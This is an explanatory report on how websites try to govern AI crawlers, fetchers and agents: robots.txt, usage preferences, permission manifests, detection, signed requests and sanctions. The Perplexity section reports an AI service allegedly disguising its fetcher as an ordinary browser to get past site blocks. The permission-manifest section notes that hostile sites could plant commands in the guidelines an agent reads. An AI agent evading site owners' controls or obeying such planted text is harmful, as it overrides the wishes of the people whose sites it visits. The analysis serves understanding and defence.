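A shopping agent that works in a normal browser fits the exemption most literally. It can run the page's scripts, load the advertisements and send the browser's usual name. But it can also put things in a basket, reserve stock and place orders, which robots.txt can't regulate. A shop can disallow the address of its checkout page, but it can't use the file to say that an agent may place an order once its user has confirmed it.

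Cloudflare puts all three cases in one class. In July 2026 it began to sort AI traffic into search, training and "agent", the last being for programs that act in real time on a person's behalf. PPC Land reports that the agent class includes both ChatGPT-User and models that drive a Chrome browser. Site owners can use it to refuse fetchers whose operators say robots.txt doesn't apply to them, but it groups a program that fetches a single pasted link with the research agent. A rule meant to protect servers would work better if it were based on how many pages the software chooses and how fast it requests them.

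### What the companies promise

The large AI companies have published incompatible positions on fetchers. OpenAI states its position in its own documentation. PPC Land and Search Engine Journal report Anthropic's and Perplexity's positions, and PPC Land also reports Google's. Chen and colleagues found no position on fetchers in xAI's documentation.

| Company | Fetcher | Position on robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
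| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | The rules "may not apply", because a user starts the request |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Respects the file, with no exception for users' requests |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally ignores the file, for the same reason as OpenAI |
| Google | Google-Agent and other user-triggered fetchers | Generally ignore the file, because a person asked for the page |
| xAI | No published name | No stated position |

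OpenAI still tells site owners to use robots.txt for its other crawlers. A site that disallows OAI-SearchBot can appear in ChatGPT's search answers only as a plain navigational link. An owner who disallows both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User to keep OpenAI away therefore loses visibility in those answers, but ChatGPT-User may still fetch the site's pages.

Anthropic's stricter reading puts it at a disadvantage. According to TollBit figures reported by PPC Land, 26 per cent of North American sites and 9 per cent of European ones disallow Claude-User. If Anthropic keeps its promise, Claude can't fetch those sites' pages for a user, while competitors can fetch pages even from sites that disallow the competitors' own programs. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to adopt the others' interpretation, which it could do by changing its documentation, as OpenAI did.

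### What the fetchers did

*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, a study by Chen and colleagues, provides evidence on how far fetchers behave like browsers. The address of each test page contained a tag for the service under test, so the researchers could recognize its requests even when it used a browser's name. Each page also contained unguessable codes. After a service had fetched a page to find one code, the researchers asked it for a different code on the same page. If it answered correctly and the server's log showed no new request, it must have kept the page and not just its earlier answer, which didn't contain the second code.

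The paper's abstract states that OpenAI and xAI "do not honor robots.txt". That claim goes further than the experiment's evidence, because neither test site had a ban for them to disobey. Claude-User, the only fetcher the researchers saw reading the file, kept its copy of the rules for about an hour, so a new ban could take that long to take effect. OpenAI's fetcher can't follow a ban it hasn't read unless OpenAI gives it the rules that another of its crawlers has read.

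xAI's fetcher called itself a browser, but it requested pages less like one than OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers did. For an ordinary question about one page, the OpenAI and Anthropic fetchers typically sent one request, while xAI's sent a median of six. When a test page redirected visitors in an endless loop, OpenAI's fetcher followed one redirect and Anthropic's followed nine, but xAI's made between 57 and 77 requests. The researchers saw no sign that any of the three ran the scripts on a page, as a browser does.

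The strongest support for the view that a fetcher is more than a browser comes from tests of stored copies. In every completed trial, the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI APIs reused a page fetched for one customer to serve another. Among the consumer apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat shared pages between separate logins every time, and Grok did so in two runs out of three. Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again for the second login.

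The researchers then served pages with 19 different caching instructions, including "private", which means shared caches should not store the page, and "no-store", which means no cache should.

OpenAI and xAI ignored the instructions. Anthropic did too at first, but from 17 October 2026 it fetched a new copy of "no-store" pages for every question, while still reusing "private" ones.

Anthropic could make its change on its own, without a new standard. The change was incomplete, since Anthropic still answered many questions on public websites from old copies of "no-store" pages. In a separate test, the researchers found no case of one customer receiving a page personalized through another customer's link.

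Reuse spares a site some requests, but it can also do harm. After the researchers repaired a page that had returned an error, Anthropic's service didn't check it again and kept telling users it was broken for as long as the researchers kept asking, up to about 11 hours. These results come from two new websites with almost no other visitors, and the companies may treat established sites differently.

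### From who fetches to what for

Since 2024 the internet's standards bodies have been trying to define preferences that depend on what a company does with a page, so that it matters less which program collected it. The Internet Architecture Board, which plans for the internet's long-term development, held a workshop in September 2024 with AI companies, publishers and civil society groups. In *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (RFC 9969), Nottingham and Krishnan (2026) identify timing as the main difficulty. A site states its wishes when a crawler visits, but a company may decide how to use the page much later, and may have obtained it from someone else's crawl. Once a model has learned from a page, nobody can switch off that page's influence for particular tasks, so a preference such as "non-commercial only" can't be applied to a general-purpose model after training.

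One workshop participant said that "robots.txt is broken and we broke it". Many blamed a lack of trust, which they most often put down to having no way to check whether companies followed the preferences. Yet the workshop broadly agreed that the first standards should leave out enforcement, audits and ways of identifying crawlers. Leaving these out made agreement easier, but the main cause of distrust remained.

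The IETF set up a working group on AI preferences in January 2025 and hoped to have specifications by that September. Its final call for comments that month drew an unexpected response, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). The IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), an AI-generated account of a March 2026 meeting, reports that the call failed to produce consensus and that the editors removed the most disputed terms.

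In April 2026 the group provisionally agreed to separate access from use. Robots.txt and technical barriers would govern whether a program may fetch a page, and the new preferences would govern what its operator does with the page afterwards. The group then argued about whether to add a category for retrieval, in which a service gives fetched pages to a model so it can answer a question. Supporters said retrieval was replacing search traffic, and that garbled answers, such as recipes stitched together from several sites, damaged publishers' reputations. One participant objected that controlling how people use information after it is published conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web.

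The objectors have prevailed so far. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the group's August 2026 draft, defines only two categories, AI model training and search. Search covers links and short excerpts but excludes generated summaries. A companion draft, *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), lets a site state these preferences in robots.txt or in a header sent with each page. The vocabulary draft carries a warning that it does not reflect the group's consensus, and it leaves recipients free to decide whether to follow a preference.

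Several companies hold that the old rule about access doesn't cover live fetching, and the new vocabulary for use has no term for it. But participants at the April meeting agreed that the preference about training applies if a service also trains a model on what it retrieves.

Training is where the companies have found it easiest to cooperate. On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic published a proposal that uses the existing format of robots.txt but puts a purpose where the crawler's name would go:

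```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

*Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* (Kelley) adds no new commands to the file. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that all four companies plan to follow the signal. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google early in the year, while OpenAI and Anthropic have given no date. Site owners will no longer need to know the name of each company's training crawler, so the norm will also cover crawlers they have never heard of, provided the operator has adopted the signal.

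A crawler can honor the signal and still fetch the page. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* makes a commitment that covers only the training of foundation models and leaves the company's existing crawler controls in place. Google will also keep pages that carry the signal out of Gemini answers that draw on web pages. The same two lines will therefore have different effects at different companies, which is one of the problems the 2024 workshop was meant to solve. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, describes the announcement as part of a years-long dispute between publishers and AI companies in courts and standards bodies, and complains that much of the coverage left out this context.

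### Rules for what an agent may do

None of these preferences would help the shop that wants agents to browse freely but to ask before they buy. Several proposals would let sites publish more detailed rules in a file. One, ai.txt, lets a site allow or forbid training, indexing and summarizing for particular pages or parts of pages. *AI.TXT* (Cardillo, 2026) separately proposes a different format with the same file name that also covers licences and attribution, so a program that finds an ai.txt file may not be able to read it.

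Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a file called agent-permissions.json, which covers what an agent does on a page. A shop could write this rule:

```
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#place-order",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
}
```

The selector picks out the order button in the page's code, and the last line requires a person to approve the click. Other rules can forbid an action or limit how often an agent may perform it, for example to ten posts an hour. The file can also direct agents to a programming interface, which usually uses fewer resources on both sides than clicking through pages. These rules apply to any agent that clicks the button, whether the program counts as a crawler or a browser.

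The software that connects the model to the browser can check such a rule before each click and block any click it forbids, so compliance doesn't depend on the model. Marro and colleagues built a library that supports this. The file may also contain guidelines in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending users direct messages. These go into the model's instructions, but the model may not follow them. A hostile site could also use them to insert its own commands, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the whole file as untrusted.

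A limit of ten posts an hour has the same weakness as arXiv's three-second pause, because a hundred agents from one company can each follow it and together publish a thousand posts an hour.

Marro and colleagues suspect that many agents would comply if sites told them what was allowed, but did not test this. They expect the file to suit shops, booking services and archives, which gain when an agent completes a task, better than sites that depend on advertising. They put most of their hope in the developers of popular agent software. If those developers switch the checks on by default, an operator will have to deliberately choose to ignore the rules, much as a server's operator has to choose to replace CUBIC.

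## Detection and identity: finding out who broke a rule

An operator who switches off a default check can ignore a site's rules without consequences if nobody notices. To respond, a resource owner has to find out whether a program broke a rule, which program it was, and who is responsible for it. Suppose a shop's server records a visit to a page that the shop's robots.txt file disallows. The record is good evidence that a visitor broke the rule, but the name the visitor gave may be false. Even if the shop identifies the visitor as a popular open-source agent, thousands of people could have been running it.

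### Testing a flow at the router

The idea of catching senders that don't slow down is older than TCP's congestion control. Floyd cites a 1984 proposal that gateways (now called routers) should disconnect computers that ignored a request to slow down. The proposal called detecting them "non-trivial".

Floyd and Fall (1999), in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, worked out how a router might do it. They thought that social pressure discouraged vendors from selling aggressive software, but that pressure alone was no longer enough for such a large internet. Their main test compares a flow's speed with the TCP-friendly rate, 1.22 × MSS / (RTT × √p). The router needs four numbers:

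- **The flow's speed.** If the router drops packets at random, a flow that accounts for a fifth of the drops probably accounts for about a fifth of the traffic. The router can therefore estimate the speed of large flows from its list of recent drops.
- **The loss rate, p.** The router uses the share of all arriving packets that it has dropped.
- **The packet size, MSS.** Almost all packets on the internet were 1,500 bytes or smaller.
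- **The round-trip time, RTT.** The router can't measure this, because it sees only one point on the path. It assumes the shortest possible time, which is twice the delay of the link attached to it.

The router assumes the shortest possible round trip, so it errs in the flow's favour. On a link with a delay of 20 milliseconds and a loss rate of 1 per cent, it assumes a round trip of 40 milliseconds and allows each flow about 3.7 megabits per second. A flow whose real round trip is 100 milliseconds should send at no more than 1.5 megabits per second, so it could send at twice its proper rate and still pass. If the link's delay is only 1 millisecond, the limit rises to 73 megabits per second, and the test will catch almost none of the flows that break the rule.

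Floyd and Fall also proposed a test that doesn't need the round-trip time. By the same formula, a TCP flow should halve its speed when the loss rate quadruples. In their example, the router flags a flow if the loss rate has more than quadrupled and the flow still sends at over 90 per cent of its earlier speed. A flow can pass this test and still get more bandwidth than its neighbours if it starts much too fast and then slows down when the loss rate rises.

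A router that has flagged a flow can limit it to the speed of compliant flows or slow it further. Only the harsher limit leaves a cheating flow worse off than a compliant one, but it also does more damage when the router flags a flow by mistake. Floyd and Fall wanted any restriction lifted once the flow had slowed down properly.

They conceded that a busy backbone router might be unable to sort its traffic into individual flows. Overhead was still an obstacle 16 years later, when Baker and Fairhurst (2015), in *IETF Recommendations Regarding Active Queue Management*, called for research into ways of identifying unresponsive flows at "an acceptable overhead cost". There is little sign that network operators ever used the test. Welzl (2003), in *Testing TCP-friendliness at routers*, asked a mailing list of internet researchers whether anyone did, but a lack of replies would be only weak evidence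 that nobody did.

The test also works only if people agree on what the rule is. In 1999, Floyd and Fall could write that every compliant version of TCP had kept to the same limits since 1988. CUBIC, now an official standard, is allowed to exceed those limits on fast, long paths, so a flow can fail the test without breaking any rule. Even when a router correctly identifies an offending flow, it has only a pair of addresses and port numbers, which don't show who is responsible, and an application can keep changing its port numbers.

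### Receivers that report falsely

*TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver* (Savage, Cardwell and colleagues, 1999) showed that the receiving end of a connection can cheat too. This matters because a web server has limited reason to send too fast, while the person downloading a page wants more speed. A sender speeds up when acknowledgements arrive, without verifying them. A receiver that falsely acknowledges packets can therefore make a rule-following sender transmit as fast as the downloader wants, and the sender's owner gets the blame for the congestion.

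The remedy is to make the receiver prove what it has received. The sender puts a random number, called a nonce, in each packet, and the receiver reports the running total. If the first three packets carry 4, 9 and 2, the correct totals are 4, 13 and 15. A receiver that never got the second packet doesn't have the 9, so it can only guess at 13.

The IETF published an experimental version for networks whose routers mark packets to warn of congestion. A receiver might conceal the marks to get data faster. The sender gives each packet one of two codes at random, and a router's mark overwrites the code. To hide the mark, the receiver has to guess the original code, and it will be right half the time. The chance of hiding ten marks without a wrong guess is 1 in 1,024. An honest receiver never has to guess, so the check doesn't flag it as cheating. The check also uses almost no resources.

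Hardly anyone adopted it. *Relaxing Restrictions on Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) Experimentation* (Black, 2018) cites a study that checked popular web servers for use of both codes. It found none among 581,711 IPv4 servers and four among 17,028 IPv6 servers, and those four were possibly due to equipment faults. The IETF ended the experiment and released the second code for other uses, such as L4S.

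One weakness was that the receiver's software had to support the check. ICIR's *Re-ECN and the ECN Nonce*, a note from the research centre where Floyd worked, points out that a TCP sender can't distinguish a receiver that refuses to cooperate from one that lacks the feature. A sender could favour receivers that give proof, but while almost none do, assuming that the others are cheating would penalize almost every receiver.

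A QUIC sender can detect false acknowledgements without the receiver's help. Packets are numbered, and the sender may skip some numbers at random. If it sends packets 1, 2, 3 and 5 and gets an acknowledgement for 4, it knows the acknowledgement is false and can close the connection.

The QUIC standard makes skipping packet numbers optional because the working group could not agree to require it. In *MAY is not enough! QUIC servers SHOULD skip packet numbers*, Navarre and Bonaventure (2025) tested 16 QUIC servers and found that 11, including those of Meta and Microsoft, never skipped a number. In laboratory tests, false acknowledgements made some of them send data more than 200 times as fast as they should have.

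Cloudflare's software was among the 11. According to Cloudflare's *Defending QUIC from acknowledgement-based DDoS attacks* (2025), the researchers reported the problem on 10 April and the company had fixed all its servers by 16 May. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Its servers now skip numbers at intervals that depend on how much data a connection has in transit, so that fast connections get adequate checks too. An operator could protect its own servers by making this change alone, which the older scheme had never offered.

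### Server logs and trap pages

A website's owner has an easier job than a router in one respect, because each request states which page it wants. A typical server adds a line like this invented one to its log for every request:

```
203.0.113.7 [05/Nov/2026:10:14:02] "GET /drafts/plan.html" 200 "GPTBot/1.2"
```

Each line in a web server's access log gives the network address the request came from, the time, the page, the status code and the User-Agent string, which is the name the program gave itself. Code 200 means the server delivered the page. If the User-Agent string is GPTBot's and robots.txt disallowed GPTBot from that page at the time, either GPTBot broke the rule or another program used its name.

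Software can check every request in a server log against robots.txt. Cloudflare's *New Robots.txt tab for tracking crawler compliance* describes a tool that lists each crawler that requested a disallowed page, along with its operator, the page, the rule violated and the number of violations. The log doesn't show why the crawler broke the rule. Some crawlers may not have seen the current rules, since many bots at Duke checked robots.txt too rarely to know that it had changed.

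Logs also don't show whether a crawler's operator followed rules about how a page may be used after it is fetched. Fetching a page for a search index leaves the same log entry as fetching it for training. A site that uses the new training opt-out therefore can't verify from its own records that anyone has honored it.

Some site owners set trap pages, which can catch crawlers that give no recognizable name. The owner creates a page, disallows it in robots.txt, and links to it in a way that almost no human readers will notice. A crawler that obeys the file will stay away, so a visit strongly suggests a crawler that ignored the file or never read it.

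Trap pages can also catch innocent visitors. Some browser add-ons load links before anyone clicks them, a security scanner may check every address on a site, and a curious person may read robots.txt and open whatever it forbids. Traps miss programs that don't follow links, such as a fetcher that ignores robots.txt but opens only the address a user pastes in.

### False names and the Perplexity dispute

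Identifying programs by User-Agent string can fail in two ways. A program that breaks the rules can use an ordinary browser's string and pass for a human visitor, or it can use a well-known crawler's string, so that the crawler's operator gets the blame. Few of the requests at Duke that claimed to be from Googlebot looked false, but a small site that receives one burst of false requests may permanently block an innocent company.

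The network address is better evidence, because the server sends the page to that address and an impostor who gave a false one wouldn't receive it. Operators can therefore publish the addresses their programs use. *To build a better Internet in the age of AI* (Romm and Hufnagel, 2025) praised OpenAI for doing so with GPTBot. It complained that Anthropic published only its crawler's name, so sites couldn't tell which requests came from Anthropic, and that xAI's bot didn't identify itself at all. Romm and Hufnagel work for Cloudflare, which sells bot detection.

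Published addresses protect an operator from impostors if sites check them and the list stays current. They don't expose a program that uses an unlisted address and a browser's name, as Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing in August 2025.

Techdirt's *We’re Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* quotes Cloudflare's account of its main experiment. The company bought new domains that no search engine had indexed and nobody could have found through links. It disallowed all bots in each site's robots.txt file, then asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity described their contents in detail. Cloudflare said that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared bots, Perplexity sent others that posed as an ordinary browser.

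Perplexity denied the accusation. It said Cloudflare had blamed it for traffic that came from BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers for automated programs. It also said its assistant is not a crawler.

The experiment is good evidence that Perplexity's service obtained pages from sites that had disallowed all bots, since the content was not available anywhere else. It is weaker evidence about who sent similar requests to other sites, because Cloudflare had not asked Perplexity questions about those sites and had to infer the sender from technical traces. Perplexity's point about BrowserBase matters for that wider claim, but less for the test sites, because a company that uses pages fetched by a contractor to answer a question is still responsible for the fetching.

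The test fetches broke a rule only if robots.txt binds user-triggered fetchers. Techdirt argues that it doesn't, and that Cloudflare confused bulk scraping with a person asking a tool to look at one site. Its editor uses an AI tool to check his articles against sources he lists, and the tool won't read some news sites.

This argument justifies the fetching but not the disguise. A program that is entitled to a page can request it under its own name. If it poses as a browser, the site's owner can't tell that there is a program to refuse. The best excuse for the disguise is that when sites block programs by name, the ones that give their real names are the easiest to block. Techdirt describes the difficulties of Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web for researchers and openly identifies its crawler. Many sites now block it because AI companies also use its archive.

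### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposal to replace names that anyone can copy with signatures that only the operator can produce. It uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key makes signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them but can't make new ones. It works like this:

1. The operator creates the two keys, keeps the private one secret, and publishes the public one in a directory on its own website.
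2. Before each request, the operator's program combines the name of the site it is contacting with the current time and an expiry time, and signs the result with the private key.
3. It sends the signature along with the request, and says where to find the directory.
4. The receiving site, or a company such as Cloudflare that protects it, gets the public key from the directory and keeps a copy for later requests.
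5. It checks that the signature matches the request and hasn't expired. If so, the request came from someone who holds the operator's private key, and the site can apply whatever rule it has for that operator.

An impostor can write "GPTBot" in a request but can't sign it with OpenAI's key. A stolen signature works only for the site named in it and only until it expires. An operator that signs its requests can also change its network addresses without updating a list.

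The scheme builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing web requests, but in 2025 its own specifications were still IETF drafts. That year, Romm and Hufnagel reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was already signing its requests and that Vercel, a web hosting company, had begun to check signatures. Cloudflare, which developed the scheme, also sells a service that charges crawlers for access, and that service is easier to run when crawlers can prove who they are.

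A signature links a crawler's visits to each other, so a site can hold a record of bad behaviour against whoever keeps using the same key. It doesn't prove good conduct, because a crawler can sign every request and still ignore robots.txt, just as a spammer can send properly authenticated email. It also doesn't prove that the operator is a known or reputable company. Anyone can register a domain, publish a key there and start signing, then drop the domain once it has a bad reputation.

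Signatures therefore protect innocent operators from blame better than they expose violators, since a violator can choose not to sign. An unsigned request may come from a person, an old crawler or a disguised agent. The nonce had the same problem. A site could give signed programs better service, but refusing all unsigned visitors would shut out every human reader whose browser doesn't sign.

Even a valid signature may identify only one of the responsible parties. If ChatGPT's agent places a fraudulent order, the signature identifies OpenAI, and only OpenAI can tell which customer gave the instruction. With an open-source agent, the person running the program may hold the key, and there may be no company behind it. Romm and Hufnagel want every AI bot's operator to publish the name of the legal entity responsible and a contact for complaints, much as Koster asked robot writers in 1993 to include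 an e-mail address. Some researchers have also proposed identifiers for individual agents.

### Recognizing agents by their behaviour

A site can also try to recognize agents that don't identify themselves. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether six web agents leave distinctive traces, or fingerprints. They built a website with several small tasks, such as submitting a form, finding a button that appears only when the mouse is over a panel, and answering a quiz. Each agent went through the site 30 times with the same instructions. Thirty people also did the tasks, and three conventional crawlers each visited 30 times.

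The researchers recorded the timing of each visitor's requests, the headers it sent, how it set up its encrypted connection, and what it did on the page. They repeatedly trained a program to identify visitors, each time leaving out some visits to test it on.

| Evidence used | Visits identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 86% |
| Encrypted connection | 77% |
| Request headers | 82% |
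| Behaviour on the page | 100% |
| All four | 100% |

The figures for behaviour and for all four leave out the crawlers, which don't run the scripts that record behaviour.

Some agents were easy to identify. In 89 per cent of its requests, the open-source agent Browser Use sent combinations of headers that no real browser would produce. Another, Skyvern, filled in forms without pressing any keys. The agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could be told apart by their mouse movements and typing, but their connections and headers looked almost identical, and the program never correctly identified Google's from either.

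The perfect score required evidence from a whole visit, but a site that wants to protect a page has to decide before delivering it. After three requests, the combined evidence scored only a little over 60 per cent on a measure that counts both missed and mistaken identifications. The fetchers that Chen and colleagues studied also showed no sign of running scripts, so a site would have only the weaker evidence to identify them.

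The program's task was also easier than a real site's. Every visitor belonged to a group in its training data, whereas a real site gets visits from new agents and new versions of old ones. Four of the six agents skipped the page with the last task in all 30 runs, and the program's data included which pages each visitor had opened, so it may have learned a quirk of this test. To protect their privacy, all the human participants used the researchers' laptop, so what the program learned about human connections and headers may partly describe that one computer. When Kang and colleagues removed the details most likely to reveal a visitor's equipment, the program still identified every visit from behaviour, but its score for recognizing people from their connections fell from 0.97 to 0.84.

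Operators may also try to make their agents look like people. Kang and colleagues argue that doing this consistently across all four kinds of evidence would take a lot of resources, but they left testing that claim to later work. They acknowledge that their method can't identify an agent that imitates a person perfectly.

A fingerprint identifies the software, not its operator. A site may learn that its visitor was Browser Use, but anyone can download Browser Use. Blocking Browser Use because one operator abused it also blocks everyone else who uses it.

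### When most of the accused are innocent

A test that is right about almost everyone can still be wrong about most of those it accuses, if few visitors break the rules. Imagine a site with 100,000 visits a day and a detector that flags 95 per cent of violators and, by mistake, 1 per cent of everyone else. How many of its accusations are false depends on how common violators are:

| Visits by violators | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
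|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 500 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 51% |
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 91% |

The detector is equally accurate in each row. If violators make half the visits, the site can block every visitor the detector flags and turn away few innocent ones. If violators make one visit in a thousand, ten of every eleven visitors the site blocks are innocent.

An error rate of 1 per cent may also be optimistic. Kang and colleagues' program mistook none of the 30 people for an agent, but a detector that wrongly flags one person in ten would still have about a 4 per cent chance of making no mistakes in a sample of 30. With a 10 per cent error rate and 1,000 violating visits, the site would flag 9,900 innocent visits along with 950 violating ones.

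A second detector can greatly reduce the number of innocent visits flagged. Suppose the site acts only when two detectors agree, and each has the error rates in the table. If there are 1,000 violating visits and the detectors' mistakes are unrelated, both will flag about 900 of those visits and only about 10 innocent ones. In practice, their mistakes will often be related. For example, both may mistake a blind person for an agent because the person's software fills in forms without a mouse.

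The acceptable number of mistakes also depends on what happens to the visitors the site flags. If the site makes them wait two seconds, 990 mistakes a day delay innocent visitors by a total of 33 minutes. If a hospital's booking site blocks them, some of those 990 visitors may not get an appointment.

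## Sanctions: refusal, blocklists and courts

A site that turns away a visitor it has caught breaking a rule protects itself from that visitor, and may also give the visitor's operator a reason to keep the rule next time. Such a refusal is a sanction, a cost that somebody imposes after a breach. It deters only if someone notices the breach, the cost falls on whoever decides how the program behaves, and the punisher can afford to impose it. An operator that cares only about money will keep the rule if:

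gain < chance of detection × penalty

Suppose ignoring a site's crawl delay saves an operator $20 and the site catches one breach in 20. The penalty has to exceed $400 to deter the operator. If the site can only block the crawler, and losing its pages costs the operator $50, the expected penalty is $2.50 and the operator does better by ignoring the delay. If 100 such sites share a blocklist and all refuse the crawler, the penalty rises to $5,000 and the expected penalty to $250, so the operator does better by waiting.

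Sharing a list also multiplies the damage from mistakes. If the list is accurate, the operator is $230 better off waiting, because it gives up the $20 but avoids an expected penalty of $250. If the sites wrongly list 1 per cent of the operators that wait, waiting has an expected cost of $50, and the advantage shrinks to $180. A list that punished innocent and guilty operators equally often would give operators no reason to comply.

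### Email: from open relays to shared blocklists

Email has the longest record of sanctions on the internet. Its basic protocol, from 1982, lets a sending computer put any name in the sender's address. Many early mail servers were also open relays, which accepted messages from strangers and passed them on to anyone. Administrators ran them as a courtesy to one another when many computers had unreliable connections and needed help delivering their mail.

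In the 1990s, spammers began exploiting this courtesy. A spammer could give an open relay one copy of a message and a long list of recipients, leaving the relay's owner to pay for the deliveries and receive the complaints. Closing a relay took some work and mostly benefited strangers, so many administrators were slow to do it.

In 1997 the engineer Paul Vixie started the Realtime Blackhole List of network addresses he held responsible for spam. Other lists followed, including those of Spamhaus. Some listed any open relay their operators could find, whether or not a spammer had used it. A mail server checks such a list through the internet's directory of domain names. To check the address 192.0.2.25, it reverses the numbers and looks up a name like 25.2.0.192.blocklist.example. If the directory returns an entry, the address is on the list, and the server can refuse the message.

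Each mail server's owner decides whether to use a blocklist, but when thousands use the same one, a listing can cut a sender off from much of the world's email. Administrators of open relays who had ignored strangers' complaints began hearing from their own users, who couldn't send mail. Open relays went from common to rare within several years. Spam continued because spammers switched to home computers they had infected with malware.

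The lists also harmed people who had done nothing wrong. A listing affects everyone who shares the address, and some list operators listed a provider's other customers so that those customers would put pressure on the provider. When the operator of the Osirusoft list gave up in 2003 after attacks on its servers, the list began to report every address as listed, and mail servers that still relied on it refused everyone's mail. In 2007 Spamhaus listed a mail server of Austria's domain registry, which had declined to delete domains used for fraud because it believed Austrian law didn't allow it to.

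Senders who thought a listing unfair could sue, with uncertain results. An American court awarded the marketing company e360 Insight $11.7 million against Spamhaus in 2006, after Spamhaus stopped defending the case. By 2011, appeals had reduced the award to $3.

### Sender authentication and the 2024 requirements

A blocklist of network addresses is less useful against spammers who keep changing theirs. Engineers therefore developed three ways to link a message to a domain name, which the owner can't change so easily without losing its reputation:

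- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework). A domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiver checks whether the message came from one of them.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The sender signs each message, and the receiver checks the signature with a public key that the domain's owner publishes.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance). The receiver checks that the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line. The domain's owner also publishes a request to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

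A spammer's message that appears to come from bank.example may pass SPF for the spammer's own domain, but it fails DMARC because that domain doesn't match the one the reader sees. If the spammer openly uses a newly registered domain, the message can pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC.

Many senders didn't bother to authenticate their mail while it arrived without authentication. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let people leave marketing lists with one click, and keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3 per cent. Google defines bulk senders as those that send about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for Outlook.com in May 2025. Mail that doesn't comply may go to the spam folder or not arrive at all.

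These rules meet the conditions for deterrence unusually well. The receiving server checks every message, so it almost always detects missing authentication. If Google refuses a sender's mail, the sender loses access to a large share of its readers, while Google loses very little.

Google reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65 per cent, and that users received 265 billion fewer of them in 2024. But spam can also be authenticated. The security company Kaspersky classed about 46 per cent of the world's email as spam in 2023 and 47 per cent in 2024. Its figures and Google's cover different mail, but they suggest that the requirements greatly increased authentication without reducing the proportion of email that is spam. Recipients may still see less spam, since authentication helps filters recognize senders.

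Small senders and volunteers bore some of the burden. Forwarding a message can break SPF, and a mailing list that adds a footer can break DKIM. When Yahoo asked receivers in 2014 to reject mail that failed DMARC, its users' messages to mailing lists began to bounce, and list operators had to find workarounds.

The full 2024 requirements apply only to bulk senders, but Google asks every sender to use SPF or DKIM and stay below the same complaint rate. For someone who sends 200 messages, one complaint is a rate of 0.5 per cent. Carlos Fenollosa, a programmer, gave up running his own mail server in 2022 after 23 years because large providers, which he called an oligopoly, kept rejecting or hiding his mail. His essay is one person's account, but it describes a lasting problem with reputation systems. A small server sends too little mail to earn a good reputation, and it may share a range of IP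 addresses with spammers.

### Routing promises with mild sanctions

Network operators have tried to maintain a norm with much weaker penalties. Operators announce to neighbouring networks which addresses can be reached through their own, and a false announcement can send traffic to the wrong place. Under the Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), which began in 2014, members promise to filter out false announcements, register their routes in public databases and keep their contact details current. A member that breaks these promises can lose its membership but faces little other penalty.

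In *Mind Your MANRS* (2022), Du, Testart and colleagues compared members' behaviour with their promises. Over 95 per cent of member networks met the requirement to register their routes, and over 83 per cent met the requirement to filter announcements. Members were also more likely than other networks to follow these practices. Joining may not have caused this difference, because careful operators had more reason to join and the programme checked applicants. The higher compliance with registration fits the incentives, since registration helps protect a network's own addresses, while filtering mostly protects other people's.

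### Blocking by content delivery networks

Few websites have as much power over crawlers as Gmail has over email senders, but content delivery networks do. These companies keep copies of websites' pages on servers around the world and receive visitors' requests on the sites' behalf, so one network can block a crawler from thousands of sites at once.

Cloudflare, which runs one of the largest such networks, announced new defaults in July 2026. Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules* that from 15 September, sites new to Cloudflare would block training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements but allow search crawlers. They reason that an advertisement indicates the owner wanted a person to see the page. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* adds that existing free accounts would also get these defaults unless their owners opted out.

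A crawler that collects pages for both search and training would have to follow the rules for both, so Googlebot, Applebot and Microsoft's BingBot would lose access wherever a site blocked training, unless the owner made an exception. This puts pressure on the companies to run separate crawlers, but a site that blocks Googlebot may also lose visitors from Google. PPC Land reported that news publishers that disallowed AI crawlers had already lost some traffic.

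Cloudflare sanctions a bot by withdrawing its "Verified" status. Its bot protection blocks programs without that status by default, but the default block is not itself a sanction, because it also stops programs that have broken no rule. Bots can lose the status by violating a site's stated wishes about how they may reuse its content. Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status across more than 20 per cent of web domains "a deterrent with teeth". The penalty is large, but violations are hard to detect because a site's logs don't show what a company does with a page after fetching it.

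Some platforms run bots for thousands of customers, so blocking a whole platform for one customer's behaviour also punishes all the others. Cloudflare proposes that such platforms name the responsible customer in a header on each request. A site could then refuse that customer and keep serving the rest, provided the platform names the customer truthfully.

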